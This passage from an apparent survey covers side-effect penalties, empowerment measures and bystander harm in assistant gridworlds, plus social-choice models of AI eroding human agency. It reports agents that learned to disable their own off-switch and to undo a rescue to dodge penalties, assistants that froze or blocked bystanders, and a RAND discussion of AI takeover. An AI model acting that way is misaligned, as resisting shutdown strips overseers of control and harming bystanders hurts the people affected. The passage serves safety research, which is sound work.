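The *inaction* baseline removes this fault by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent receives no penalty for it. But this baseline causes trouble when the task is to change what would have happened. In another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Agents with this baseline often rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so they were penalized for as long as it stayed whole. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

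In these experiments the comparison was part of the agent's reward, so a poor baseline produced bad behaviour. When an experimenter only measures an assistant, a poor baseline produces a wrong score instead. The assistant may lose points for repairs the owner made, for example, or for rescuing a vase.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task and penalises each action a by

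Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiply it by a caution setting, λ, and subtract the result from the task reward.

The method was tested in five grids, each built around one mistake the agent could make: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. A version that planned nine steps ahead avoided all five. When only the baseline was changed, to the starting state, the agent stopped the pallet and disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt.

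The stepwise baseline has its own fault, shown in the Tuesday column. Once the assistant has jammed door A, doing nothing leaves it jammed, so an experimenter who starts measuring on Tuesday finds no loss. The baseline can also miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole when the agent lets go, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing wouldn't save it. Turner and colleagues therefore compare a simulated future in which the agent acts and then stops with one in which it stops immediately.

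Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a case where even this fails. An agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated futures, and closing the door later does not remove that penalty. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would also leave the door open, so walking away adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, because in that baseline the agent never leaves home and the vase stays intact.

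Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own action. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a baseline can't separate this useful offsetting from the kind that returns the vase to the belt. They suggest leaving that distinction to the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is whole rather than for picking it up. In 2018 they favoured the stepwise baseline, but in 2020 they recommended comparing from the start of the episode.

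Their 2020 method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In a world without chance, the reward at each step is proportional to

Σ F(i) × min(Vᵢ(sₜ), Vᵢ(s′ₜ)),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Vᵢ is γ to the power of the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. Because of the minimum, a task that would have become impossible anyway adds nothing, so the agent gains nothing by rescuing it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world no behaviour earns more of this reward than the baseline policy does. They compared the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state:

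| Added reward | Sushi taken away | Vase broken | Box in corner | Side effects with two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are averages per episode for agents that calculated the reward exactly. Agents that estimated the reward with a neural network were less reliable. They put the box in the corner in about a fifth of episodes, although the baseline still cut how often they took the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

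### What doing nothing means

All these baselines need a definition of doing nothing, which is easy in a grid where the agent can stand still. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the passenger looks harmless by comparison. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better baseline but don't know how to define such a policy for tasks in general.

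When an assistant is already holding a door open, whether letting go restricts the participant depends on what counts as the assistant doing nothing. Letting go is a restriction if doing nothing means keeping its arm where it is, but not if it means never having been switched on. The first definition suits people who have come to rely on the assistant, while the second is better for deciding whether to install it.

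When outcomes depend on chance, comparing averages can hide an assistant's effect. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. An assistant might prevent all of these accidents but break the vase itself in one run out of ten. The vase would break as often as before, so a comparison of averages would find no effect. The experimenter should pair each run of the tested assistant with a reference run that uses the same random draws, which shows whether the vase would have survived without the tested assistant. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this outside a simulation.

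### Random and best available assistants

In Disempower-Grid, Yang and colleagues use an assistant that acts at random as the reference, which avoids having to define what doing nothing means. But if its random actions are as disruptive as the Shuffler's, the participant has no empowerment left under the reference, and the comparison can't show that any tested assistant restricts the participant. The reference also changes with the list of available actions. If a programmer adds ten new ways to jam a door, the random assistant will jam doors more often, and every other assistant will look better without having changed.

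Comparing an assistant with the best available one has the opposite fault, because anything short of the best counts as a restriction. The Idle assistant would start to count as restricting people once someone invented the Opener, even though its own behavior hadn't changed. In the building, this reference has a fixed value, because a participant with four buttons can't have more than 2 bits. In a larger environment, the experimenter has only the best assistant found so far, so the measured loss grows whenever the search finds a better one. This loss is a useful measure of unused potential, but calling all of it a restriction would be misleading.

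### Gains, losses and exchanges

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that is about to be shut down can achieve more if it disables its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. In their tests, relative reachability and a version of their own method that penalised only losses both failed for this reason.

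That argument concerns the agent's options. If an experimenter applied it to the participant's options, the Opener would get a penalty of 0.415 bits for freeing two doors. A test of whether an assistant preserves human choice should keep the sign of the change to distinguish gains from losses.

Even a signed difference in empowerment can fail to show a loss. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) imagine an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. This replaces one set of possibilities with another of the same size, so empowerment may not change. In the building, an assistant has the same effect if it frees doors C and D but jams A and B. The next table compares this assistant with the others, using Idle as the reference. For reachability, we calculate R for the participant instead of the agent, without discounting, and count the hall as a state the participant has already reached.

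| Tested assistant | Empowerment lost | Average reachability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Opener | −0.415 bits | 0 |
| Carrier | 1.585 bits | 0.2 |
| Shuffler | 1.585 bits | 0.3 |
| Frees C and D, jams A and B | 0 bits | 0.4 |

The assistant that exchanges the doors has the largest loss of reachability and no loss of empowerment. For someone who needs room A, the exchange is a serious restriction. But the Carrier scores well on reachability because it loses only room B. Reachability, like the count of rooms, does not measure influence. An experimenter who reports both reachability and empowerment can detect the exchange and the loss of influence.

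### Whose options the comparison protects

In their original form, relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks all measure what the *agent* could still do. People benefit only if the agent's options overlap with theirs. They often do overlap; a broken vase, for example, is useless to everyone. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough for the agent to avoid the corner in the crate grid. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used a single random goal to avoid many side effects in SafeLife, a set of large, chaotic worlds built on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method to any scoring function and adjusts λ while the agent is running, which limits how often bad outcomes occur over the long term.

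The agent's options and the person's stop overlapping when the agent can do something that the person can't. If a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key, its own reachable states barely change because it can open the door at any time, but the person can no longer reach the rest of the building.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, moved the measurement to other people. Their agent finishes its task and leaves, and others then act in the world it leaves behind. At the end, the agent receives an extra reward proportional to

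Σ P(V) × V(s′),

where s′ is the final state, V is a function that gives the future return someone could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability of that function. The functions may describe one person with unknown aims or several different people. A second version replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for leaving people worse off than they were but gains none for leaving them better off.

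In the building, each V is the chance of reaching one of the four rooms, and someone is equally likely to want any of them. At the start, only doors A and B work, so V(s₀) is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D.

| Assistant | Average without the cap | Average with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opener | 1 | 0.5 |
| Carrier | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shuffler | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With the cap, the Opener gets no credit for freeing C and D. The Shuffler drops below the Carrier, because its small chance of reaching C or D no longer makes up for the losses of people who want A or B. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found a similar difference in a grid where an agent played with a doll and left it for others. Without the cap, the agent moved the doll closer to most of them, but with the cap it left the doll where it was because moving it would have put one person at a disadvantage.

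They also tested how much an agent has to care about others before it behaves differently. In a small crafting world, two agents each need a key to build a box, and there is only one key. The second agent follows a fixed script. The first learns, and counts the second's reward with a weight α:

| Weight α on the other agent | What the first agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
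| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and saves the second agent 90, which is why such a small weight is enough. Many real restrictions may be just as easy to avoid, and may happen only because the assistant gives no weight to anyone's options but its user's.

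The method can also assign weights to particular people, and protecting one person can then restrict another. In another grid, one person has a garden on the shortest path to the exit. The agent walks around the garden when the owner's weight is 1, but when the weight is 10 it also builds a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer path too. The method also measures expected reward rather than influence, so an assistant that carried everyone to the room they wanted would get a perfect score.

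### Restricting and failing to help

With two references, an experimenter can separate the options an assistant took away from those it never provided. The participant has 2 bits less with the Carrier than with the Opener. The Carrier removed 1.585 of those bits, since the participant would have had them with an idle assistant, and failed to add the other 0.415. With the Idle assistant, the whole shortfall of 0.415 bits is a failure to help.

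Using a single reference for comparison can blur the line between restricting someone and failing to help them. In one of Yang and colleagues' grids, a bystander starts out trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant learns to leave the box alone because the user never needs to go there. Yang and colleagues describe this as an omission but count it as disempowerment, because an assistant acting at random would sometimes move the box and free the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would not reduce the bystander's choices.

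Both results are correct, but they support different complaints. If the robot belongs to a stranger, most people would be slower to blame it for leaving the box in place than for pushing it there. If the robot belongs to the hospital where the bystander is a patient, they may expect it to help. The simulation can show whether the robot trapped the bystander, but not whether it had a duty to move the box.

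### Losses that can be undone

A door jammed for a minute and a door welded shut reduce one-step empowerment by the same amount. Relative reachability can distinguish them through its discount. Suppose a room was one step away, and the assistant forces a detour of ten more steps. With γ = 0.99, reachability falls from 0.99 to about 0.90, a loss of 0.09. If the assistant welds the door shut and there is no other way in, the loss is 0.99. Without a discount, the loss is 0 for the detour and 1 for the weld.

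Undiscounted reachability therefore detects only permanent losses. This helped in the vase grid, where taking the vase off the belt is reversible. Agents that used undiscounted relative reachability received no penalty for the rescue, so they had no incentive to undo it. But an assistant that made every trip in the building take an hour would also receive no penalty.

It also matters who can undo the loss. The robot with the key can unlock the door, so a measure based on what the robot can reverse would count the loss as temporary, even though the person inside is stuck until the robot unlocks the door, and permanently if it breaks down. To test whether participants can recover without help, the experimenter can switch the assistant off after the restriction and record whether they get back to the reference level and how many steps it takes.

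### What to report about the comparison

A test report should state the rule the reference assistant follows, including what counts as doing nothing, and the step at which the two courses of events separate. It should give the participant's empowerment under each policy as well as the difference, because a loss of zero can mean that the participant kept everything or that the reference had already left them with nothing. The experimenter should also say whether the loss is for one step or summed over the episode. In the jammed-door example, the loss relative to an idle assistant is 0.585 bits on Monday but 2.17 bits over the three days.

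For the Carrier, such a report might read: "One-step empowerment is 0 bits with the Carrier. It is 1.585 bits with an assistant that leaves the doors as they are, 2 bits with the best possible assistant, and 0 bits with one that picks rooms at random. The participant can no longer reach room B. When we switch the Carrier off, door B works again at the next press." A reader who prefers another reference can calculate the loss from these figures without rerunning the test.

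## Helping one person at another's expense

A hospital robot that clears trolleys from a corridor for a nurse may leave them in front of a patient's door. If the experimenter measures only the nurse's options, the robot looks harmless. Earlier tests of assistants that increase people's options could easily miss this kind of harm to others, because they included only one person to assist and treated anyone else as an opponent.

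*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, November 2025) added a bystander and found that an assistant could help the user at the bystander's expense, even with no incentive to do harm. The current version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a fourth author, Zhang, and many more layouts.

### Two people in one grid

In the main experiments, Disempower-Grid uses five-by-five grids. The user and the bystander each use A* to plan a shortest route to a goal, and a new goal appears elsewhere when they arrive. They can't move boxes or walk through each other. Each earns a point for reaching their own goal, regardless of how the other does, so the scoring doesn't make them compete. In the example grids of the November version, they could even share a goal square.

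The assistant has one of four capability levels. At the lowest, it walks around the grid and pushes boxes. At the second, it can also pull boxes, so it can undo a push. At the third, it has no body and can move any box by one square. At the highest, it can also freeze the bystander for four steps. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each level and trained assistants on two objectives. One objective is the user's empowerment. The other, which they call goal inference, is the likelihood that the user reaches their goal. The name is a little misleading, since in the appendix an assistant with this objective observes the user's goal.

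Training runs for 250 rounds of 100 parallel episodes each and takes about three minutes on one graphics card. *Bystander disempowerment* is the bystander's empowerment with an assistant that acts at random minus their empowerment with the trained assistant.

### What the estimate leaves out

The appendix of the current version sets out how the simulator estimates the bystander's empowerment in a given state:

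1. The bystander takes one particular action, while the user and the assistant act at random.
2. For the other two steps of the horizon, everyone acts at random, including the bystander.
3. The simulator records the bystander's square and repeats the run many times for each possible first action.
4. It calculates the mutual information between the first action and the final square, with all first actions equally likely.

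This is effective empowerment for someone who moves at random, and it counts only one deliberate move. On an open grid with five possible moves (four directions and standing still), it comes to 0.71 bits. A person who chose all three moves could reach 25 squares, which is 4.64 bits. An experimenter therefore can't compare losses in Disempower-Grid with losses from a full three-step calculation.

Random moves give a lower bound on empowerment. The November version describes this as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but a person's effective empowerment can fall below it if they act predictably.

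More importantly, the first two steps let the assistant affect the estimate only through the state it has already produced (where the boxes are, where everyone stands and who can't move). This is because the simulator replaces the trained assistant's behaviour with random actions whenever it estimates someone's influence. In the building with four buttons, this method would give the Idle assistant, the Opener, the Carrier and the Shuffler the same score, because the participant always starts in the same hall and the simulator leaves out what each assistant would do next. The method can detect an assistant that has blocked a corridor, but not one that waits for the bystander to choose a direction and then steps in front of them.

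Freezing does affect the bystander's empowerment if the state records it. A freeze lasts four steps and the horizon is three, so a bystander whom the assistant has just frozen can't influence where they will be at the end of the horizon, and their empowerment is 0 bits.

### Which assistants did harm

When assistants that maximised the user's empowerment could move any box and freeze the bystander, they disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts. Assistants trained on goal inference did so in 96%. Each figure is based on 100 layouts, so the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

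In November, Yang and colleagues presented bystander disempowerment as a challenge to the belief that assistants are safer when they don't pursue a particular goal. But at this level of capability, an assistant that inferred and pursued the user's goal harmed bystanders far more often than one that aimed to empower the user, so the problem can't lie in empowerment alone. Neither objective gives any weight to the bystander's options.

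The 96% is more striking because the reference is a random assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which already lowers the bystander's empowerment. To count toward the 96%, a trained assistant had to leave the bystander with less empowerment than the random one did.

These results don't show how often a robot would harm bystanders in a real home. The program that generates layouts starts the user in a spot with few open spaces next to it and puts boxes around the user. It then places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path to their goal. Moving boxes can therefore help the user a lot while blocking a route that was clear for the bystander. Yang and colleagues say that disempowerment needs a bottleneck in the layout, such as a hallway only one person can pass through at a time.

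The November version, which used four hand-designed grids, shows that the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring the user's options. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four objectives: estimated empowerment, Du and colleagues' variance proxy, and Franzmeyer and colleagues' discrete and entropic choice. Each objective led to a statistically significant loss for the bystander in all four grids.

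An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than a more capable assistant did, but it disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. Limiting what a robot can do may therefore remove much of its benefit to the user without making bystanders much safer.

### How the bystander loses out

Yang and colleagues observed four ways this happens. In the simplest, an assistant with a body stands on the goal, so the bystander can't enter that square. The bystander can lose every point they would have earned there, but they lose access to only one square. An experimenter who records empowerment but not task success could overlook this.

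The assistant can also create a bottleneck. In one of the hand-designed grids, the user starts out trapped and the bystander has to leave through a hallway. The assistant pushes a box to the right, which gives the user more room but blocks the hallway. It could pull the box back, but it never does. Yang and colleagues note that the user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box.

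A third assistant leaves a trapped bystander trapped, which counts as harm only because the assistant it is compared with acts at random. The fourth freezes the bystander. In the November experiment, it learned to do this from the user's empowerment alone and did so more often as training went on. Freezing the bystander probably helps the user because people can't walk through each other, so a bystander wandering nearby makes the result of the user's moves less predictable.

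These cases differ in whether anyone had to lose empowerment. Let J_U be the user's empowerment over an episode and J_B the bystander's. An assistant trained perfectly on J_U learns a policy that maximizes J_U. Several policies may tie for the maximum, and J_B does not affect which one the assistant learns. If all of them leave J_B below its value under the reference policy, the assistant is certain to disempower the bystander. If only some do, whether the bystander is harmed depends on chance factors in training.

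In the building, suppose the user and the bystander have separate panels, and one motor can hold open either the user's door C or the bystander's door A. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment will always take the motor away from the bystander. If there is a second motor, the assistant can open C and leave A alone, but it scores no higher for leaving A alone. The box in the hallway seems to be a tie of this kind. Such ties should be easy to fix, because giving even a small weight to the bystander's options would lead the assistant to preserve them. When there is only one motor, the assistant can't preserve the bystander's options without reducing the user's.

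### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious repair is to reward the assistant for both people's influence:

J_U + J_B.

Yang and colleagues call this *joint empowerment* and take it from earlier work by van der Heiden and colleagues on agents that cooperate. They tested it on 110 layouts, and an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 (96%). The strongest assistant with the same objective did so in 27% of the generated layouts.

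Much of the difference comes from how Yang and colleagues chose the layouts. All 110 are versions of the one hand-designed grid with the hallway. The walls, boxes and starting positions stay the same, and only the key and the goal move. In these versions, people have to touch the key before the goal counts. The assistant doesn't see the goals, and the estimate of empowerment doesn't use them, so their positions matter mainly because they change where people walk. It isn't surprising that an assistant that blocked the hallway once did so again. In the four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there. The 106 cases show that the harm in this room doesn't depend on what the two people want, but they provide little evidence about other rooms.

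The rule for counting a layout as disempowering is also generous. Yang and colleagues compared average empowerment in the last five rounds of training with the average in the first five, when the assistant had learned very little. They counted a layout if the user's empowerment had gone up and the bystander's had gone down. The rule as stated sets no minimum change, so a tiny fall is enough. But it leaves out any layout in which the assistant made both people worse off.

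Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. Compared with the assistant that served only the user, it increased the bystander's task reward and reduced the user's. In the original layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the help.

The appendix to the November version reverses the split, with 51 layouts in which the bystander gained and 55 in which the rule above still counted them as disempowered. Either way, the layouts split about evenly and the effects are small. Where the bystander gained, their empowerment was 2.08% higher than with a random assistant. In the other layouts it was 0.59% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. In this room, joint empowerment mostly prevented harm to the bystander and otherwise helped them little.

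If every case had been a tie, the assistant could have spared the bystander without reducing the user's empowerment. The user's loss suggests that some cases weren't ties, but maximising the sum may also have caused part of the loss. An assistant that maximises J_U + J_B will give up one bit of the user's empowerment to gain slightly more than one bit for the bystander, even when the bystander is in no danger of falling below the reference level. An experimenter could test for this by having the assistant instead maximise the user's empowerment among the policies that leave the bystander at or above that level. The cap that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues put on their agent's reward works in a similar way.

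Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do. Yang and colleagues consider this unrealistic when there are many bystanders. A robot in a hospital lobby, for example, would encounter new people all day.

### Bystanders who don't adapt

A bystander who plans with A* can look for a way around a box that is already there, but doesn't learn that this assistant tends to block hallways. In the November version, the people had learned by trial and error next to a random assistant. Yang and colleagues froze these people's policies before training the real assistant, so they had never encountered the behaviour that would harm them.

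Real people might find ways around the harm, but adaptation can also hide a loss from this measure. Suppose a bystander learns that the hallway is usually blocked and stays in the open part of the grid. Their average three-step empowerment goes up because every move works there, even though they have given up on everything at the other end of the hallway. Someone who kept trying the hallway would have a lower score but might get through more often.

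An experimenter can separate the two effects by running the trained assistant with both kinds of bystander and recording which goals each can still attain. *Individual power*, the measure based on attainable goals, allows for this in principle. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham let people respond to the assistant's past actions, because those helped produce the present state, but not directly to its policy, because nobody can observe it.

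### Adding up power across people

With more than one person in the environment, someone has to decide how to weigh a gain for one against a loss for another. Joint empowerment weighs every bit equally. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's individual power into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I),

where I is one person's individual power, the sum runs over all the people in the environment, and ξ (xi) is a positive number. A larger ξ gives more protection to whoever has the least power.

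The formula is simplest when everyone can attain some number of goals with certainty. A person with k such goals has log₂ k bits, so with ξ = 2 they add 1/k² to the sum, and a smaller sum means a higher P. Someone with one goal adds 1, someone with two adds ¼, and someone with ten adds 1/100.

Suppose the user and the bystander in the building have separate panels, and only one door works on each. The hall counts as a goal, so each person can reach two goals. An assistant can leave the doors alone, help the user by freeing the user's other three doors and jamming the bystander's only working door, or free one more door for each person.

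| What the assistant does | User's power | Bystander's power | Sum of the two | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the doors alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Frees three doors for the user, jams the bystander's | 2.32 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits | −0.06 bits |
| Frees one door for each | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 3.17 bits | 2.17 bits |

Under the plain sum, serving the user scores higher than doing nothing, even though it leaves the bystander stuck in the hall. Under P with ξ = 2, serving the user scores much lower than doing nothing. If ξ were below about 0.35, P would rank the two the same way as the plain sum. The last assistant scores highest under both formulas, so the choice of formula matters only when the assistant can't help everyone.

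Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, as they did for individual power. P may depend only on how much power each person has, not on who they are, and it must rise when anyone's power rises. Adding an all-powerful person must not change P, because it is meant to measure disempowerment and that person isn't disempowered. A further axiom can take either of two forms. In the first, which is familiar from welfare economics, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their order. In the second, no gain for one person can make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power. Together with axioms about delay and unrelated worlds, either form leads to the formula above, with ξ as a free choice.

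If k + 1 people have 1 bit each and ξ = 2, they add (k + 1)/4 to the sum. If one of them then loses their last bit, that person alone adds 1, and the others still add something, however powerful they become. With k = 3, the group's total rises from exactly 1 to more than 1, so no gain to the three others can offset the loss. In general, this protection holds when k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

The protection weakens abruptly beyond that number. With ξ = 2 and everyone starting at 1 bit, the others need the following amounts of power to offset one person's loss of their last bit:

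| Number of others who gain | Power each of them needs afterwards |
|---|---|
| 3 | no amount is enough |
| 4 | more than 2 bits |
| 10 | more than 1.26 bits |
| 100 | more than 1.02 bits |

On a ward with 100 other people, an assistant with this objective could increase its score by locking one patient in if everyone else gained a few hundredths of a bit. To rule out any such exchange, ξ would have to be at least log₂ 101, or about 6.7, and about 20 for a city of a million people. A designer who wants to protect everyone's last bit therefore needs to know how many people the assistant will affect before choosing ξ.

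The result also depends on where the others start. If they begin with 5 bits each, their gains hardly count, and even if up to 768 of them became all-powerful, that would not make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham concede that such aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they defend it on the grounds that every individual has some minimal rights. Locking a bystander in a room is a good example of what they want to prevent.

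P also depends on who is counted. It is 1 for two people with 1 bit each but 2 for one person with 1 bit, so an assistant could raise its score by getting the bystander to leave the building. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind, along with disputes about who counts as human, in very large settings, but removing someone from the count already changes the score with two people. The experimenter should fix the list of people before the test and keep counting anyone who leaves.

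Suppose an assistant has to leave one of two people shut in the hall each day, and can either pick the same person every day or make them take turns. Heitzig and Potham add up power across people at each moment and then across time, so both schedules get the same score. Their appendix also considers working out each person's power over their whole life first, which would favour taking turns when ξ = 2. They prefer to add across people first, mostly for practical reasons such as giving the assistant a reward to learn from at every step.

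The appendix suggests that an assistant could work for its user rather than maximise everyone's power, but take only actions that aren't expected to reduce aggregate power in the long run. This rule suits the case of a user and a bystander, since a robot could favour the nurse over the patients within that limit. Nobody has reported testing it in Disempower-Grid, and the designer would still have to choose ξ.

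### When a group decides

Individual measures can miss power that people hold only together. Suppose five people share the building and decide by majority vote whether to keep room A or room B open. If the other four vote at random, any one person's choice wins 69% of the time, which gives that person about 0.10 bits of empowerment. Now suppose an assistant takes over the count, ignores four of the votes and obeys the fifth person.

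| Who decides | Empowerment of each person | Sum | P with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | 0.10 bits for all five | 0.52 bits | −2.48 bits |
| One person | 1 bit for one, 0 bits for four | 1 bit | −4.02 bits |

The last column assumes that the two rooms are the only goals and that the others can't predict how the favoured person will vote. An assistant that maximised the sum of everyone's empowerment would abolish the vote. P ranks keeping the vote higher, because it gives so much weight to the four people who would otherwise lose their say. But neither column shows that the five people together could decide the matter with certainty.

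Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that one could also calculate each group's power from the goals its members can attain together. Under majority rule, all ten possible groups of three can get the room they want, but with the assistant in charge of the count, only the six groups that include the favoured person can.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) base their whole approach on groups like these, using ideas from social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if it gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

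The table applies this to committees that decide by majority:

| Committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of them | Only people | Only AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AIs | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AIs | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| One AI | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways in which people can lose power. In the second row, two people have lost their votes and nobody has replaced them, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. In the third and fourth rows, AIs have joined the deciding group. The size and number of minimal coalitions in those rows are the same as for five people, so an observer has to look at who belongs to the coalitions. When two of the five members are AIs, people still hold a majority, but they can win without an AI's vote only if all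 three agree.

The third way is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but decides which options people see. Suppose the five people are choosing among the four rooms, and an assistant draws up a ballot that lists only A and B. Any three people can still choose between A and B, so a count based on the ballot would show no change. A count based on all four rooms would show that no group of people can get C unless the assistant lists it, which makes the assistant a member of every coalition that can decide for C. The experimenter therefore has to define the options independently of what the assistant presents, just as they have to fix the list of goals before calculating individual power.

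In the model, this process ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. The committee with one AI has such a coalition, but so does a committee of five people who must all agree, because its only decisive coalition is the whole group. Few people would say that a jury has lost its agency because its verdict must be unanimous. The number of coalitions is a warning sign only when the observer also knows who is in them and how easily the rule could be changed back.

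In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might fail to take power back from AIs. The AIs would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and it would be costly to remove AIs from so many decisions at once. Simulated tests with one assistant can examine the first reason by letting people vote to remove the assistant. Testing the loss of skills would require a simulation in which people forget what they no longer practise. Disempower-Grid can't do this because its planners are fixed.

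Moon and Boudreaux want evaluations of new AI systems to include how the systems affect who makes decisions, and RAND is developing "agency audits" for this purpose. So far they offer a model and a set of quantities to track, but no measurements of real institutions. Boudreaux would look at how often people override an AI's recommendations, among other signs. A low override rate is hard to interpret because the recommendations may be good or people may have stopped checking them. In a simulation, the experimenter can insert a plainly wrong recommendation and count how many people still accept it.

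## Telling control apart from task success

A participant who wants room A gets there every time, whether the assistant is Idle, the Opener or the Carrier. The participant's empowerment is 1.585 bits with Idle, 2 bits with the Opener and 0 bits with the Carrier, so a participant can have no control and still succeed every time. In most experiments, however, control and success rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which one a measure of choice reflects.

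### Why they usually rise together

Control and task success tend to rise together because, as Du and colleagues argued when they proposed their assistant, a person with more control over their surroundings can more easily reach whatever goal they have. If a participant is equally likely to want any of n rooms, can reach k of them and makes no mistakes, they succeed in k/n of cases. Each extra room they can reach raises both their success rate and their empowerment. Across the four assistants, empowerment correlates at 0.90 with the success rate of participants with mixed goals.

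Earlier studies validated their measures of choice against task success. Franzmeyer and colleagues looked at how well participants did at their own tasks, and Myers and colleagues used cooking scores. Good results on such a test are a reason to train assistants on the measure. They can't show that it captures anything besides success, because a measure that just copied the success rate would do even better, with a correlation of 1.

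The correlation also depends on which assistants the experimenter includes. The diary-reading assistant from earlier always takes participants to the room they want but leaves them with 0 bits of empowerment. Adding it as a fifth assistant lowers the correlation to 0.43. Experiments in which no assistant can take over, such as Du and colleagues' grid with the heavy blocks, therefore make control and success look more alike than they are.

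### Designs that separate them

One proposal is to compare assistants that succeed equally often with the same kind of participant. Any difference in control then can't be a by-product of success. The doors are matched this way by construction, but with trained assistants the experimenter has to create the match, for example by saving copies of each assistant during training and pairing copies with the same success rate. Comparing only the successful runs instead would be a mistake, because the people who succeed with a poor assistant are mostly skilled, and their own skill may make them feel more in control.

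Another proposal is to change the participant's goal partway through. Suppose room A is ten squares down a corridor and room C is five. With the Opener, the participant walks one square per step and reaches A in ten steps. A version of the Carrier that covers two squares per step gets them there in five, but puts them down only at A. If the participant finds out after four steps that they need C, they reach it after five steps in total with the Opener and ten with the Carrier, since they have to walk back from A. This test can reveal help that doesn't adapt to a new goal, but it can't prove that the participant is in charge, because an assistant that found the new goal in the participant's diary would also do well without giving them any control.

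The experimenter can also choose the goal at random after the assistant has acted, so that the assistant cannot prepare for that goal and neglect the others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did something close to this in simulation, where their agent had left before the others acted. Du and colleagues hid a randomly chosen goal from their assistants. This is a weaker version because a participant who already has a goal reveals something about it with every move. If the assistant keeps acting after the goal is chosen, it can still work out the goal and take over, so the experimenter should switch it off at that point or combine this design with a test of the participant's actions.

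To test the actions directly, the experimenter replaces what the participant did with something else and checks whether the outcome changes. Yang and colleagues did this with simulated people when they estimated influence from different first moves. In the building, suppose we pick a press at random, replace it with a different one, and keep every random draw the same:

| Assistant | How often the room changes | Empowerment |
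|---|---|---|
| Idle | 83% | 1.585 bits |
| Opener | 100% | 2 bits |
| Carrier | 0% | 0 bits |
| Shuffler that draws a room | 0% | 0 bits |
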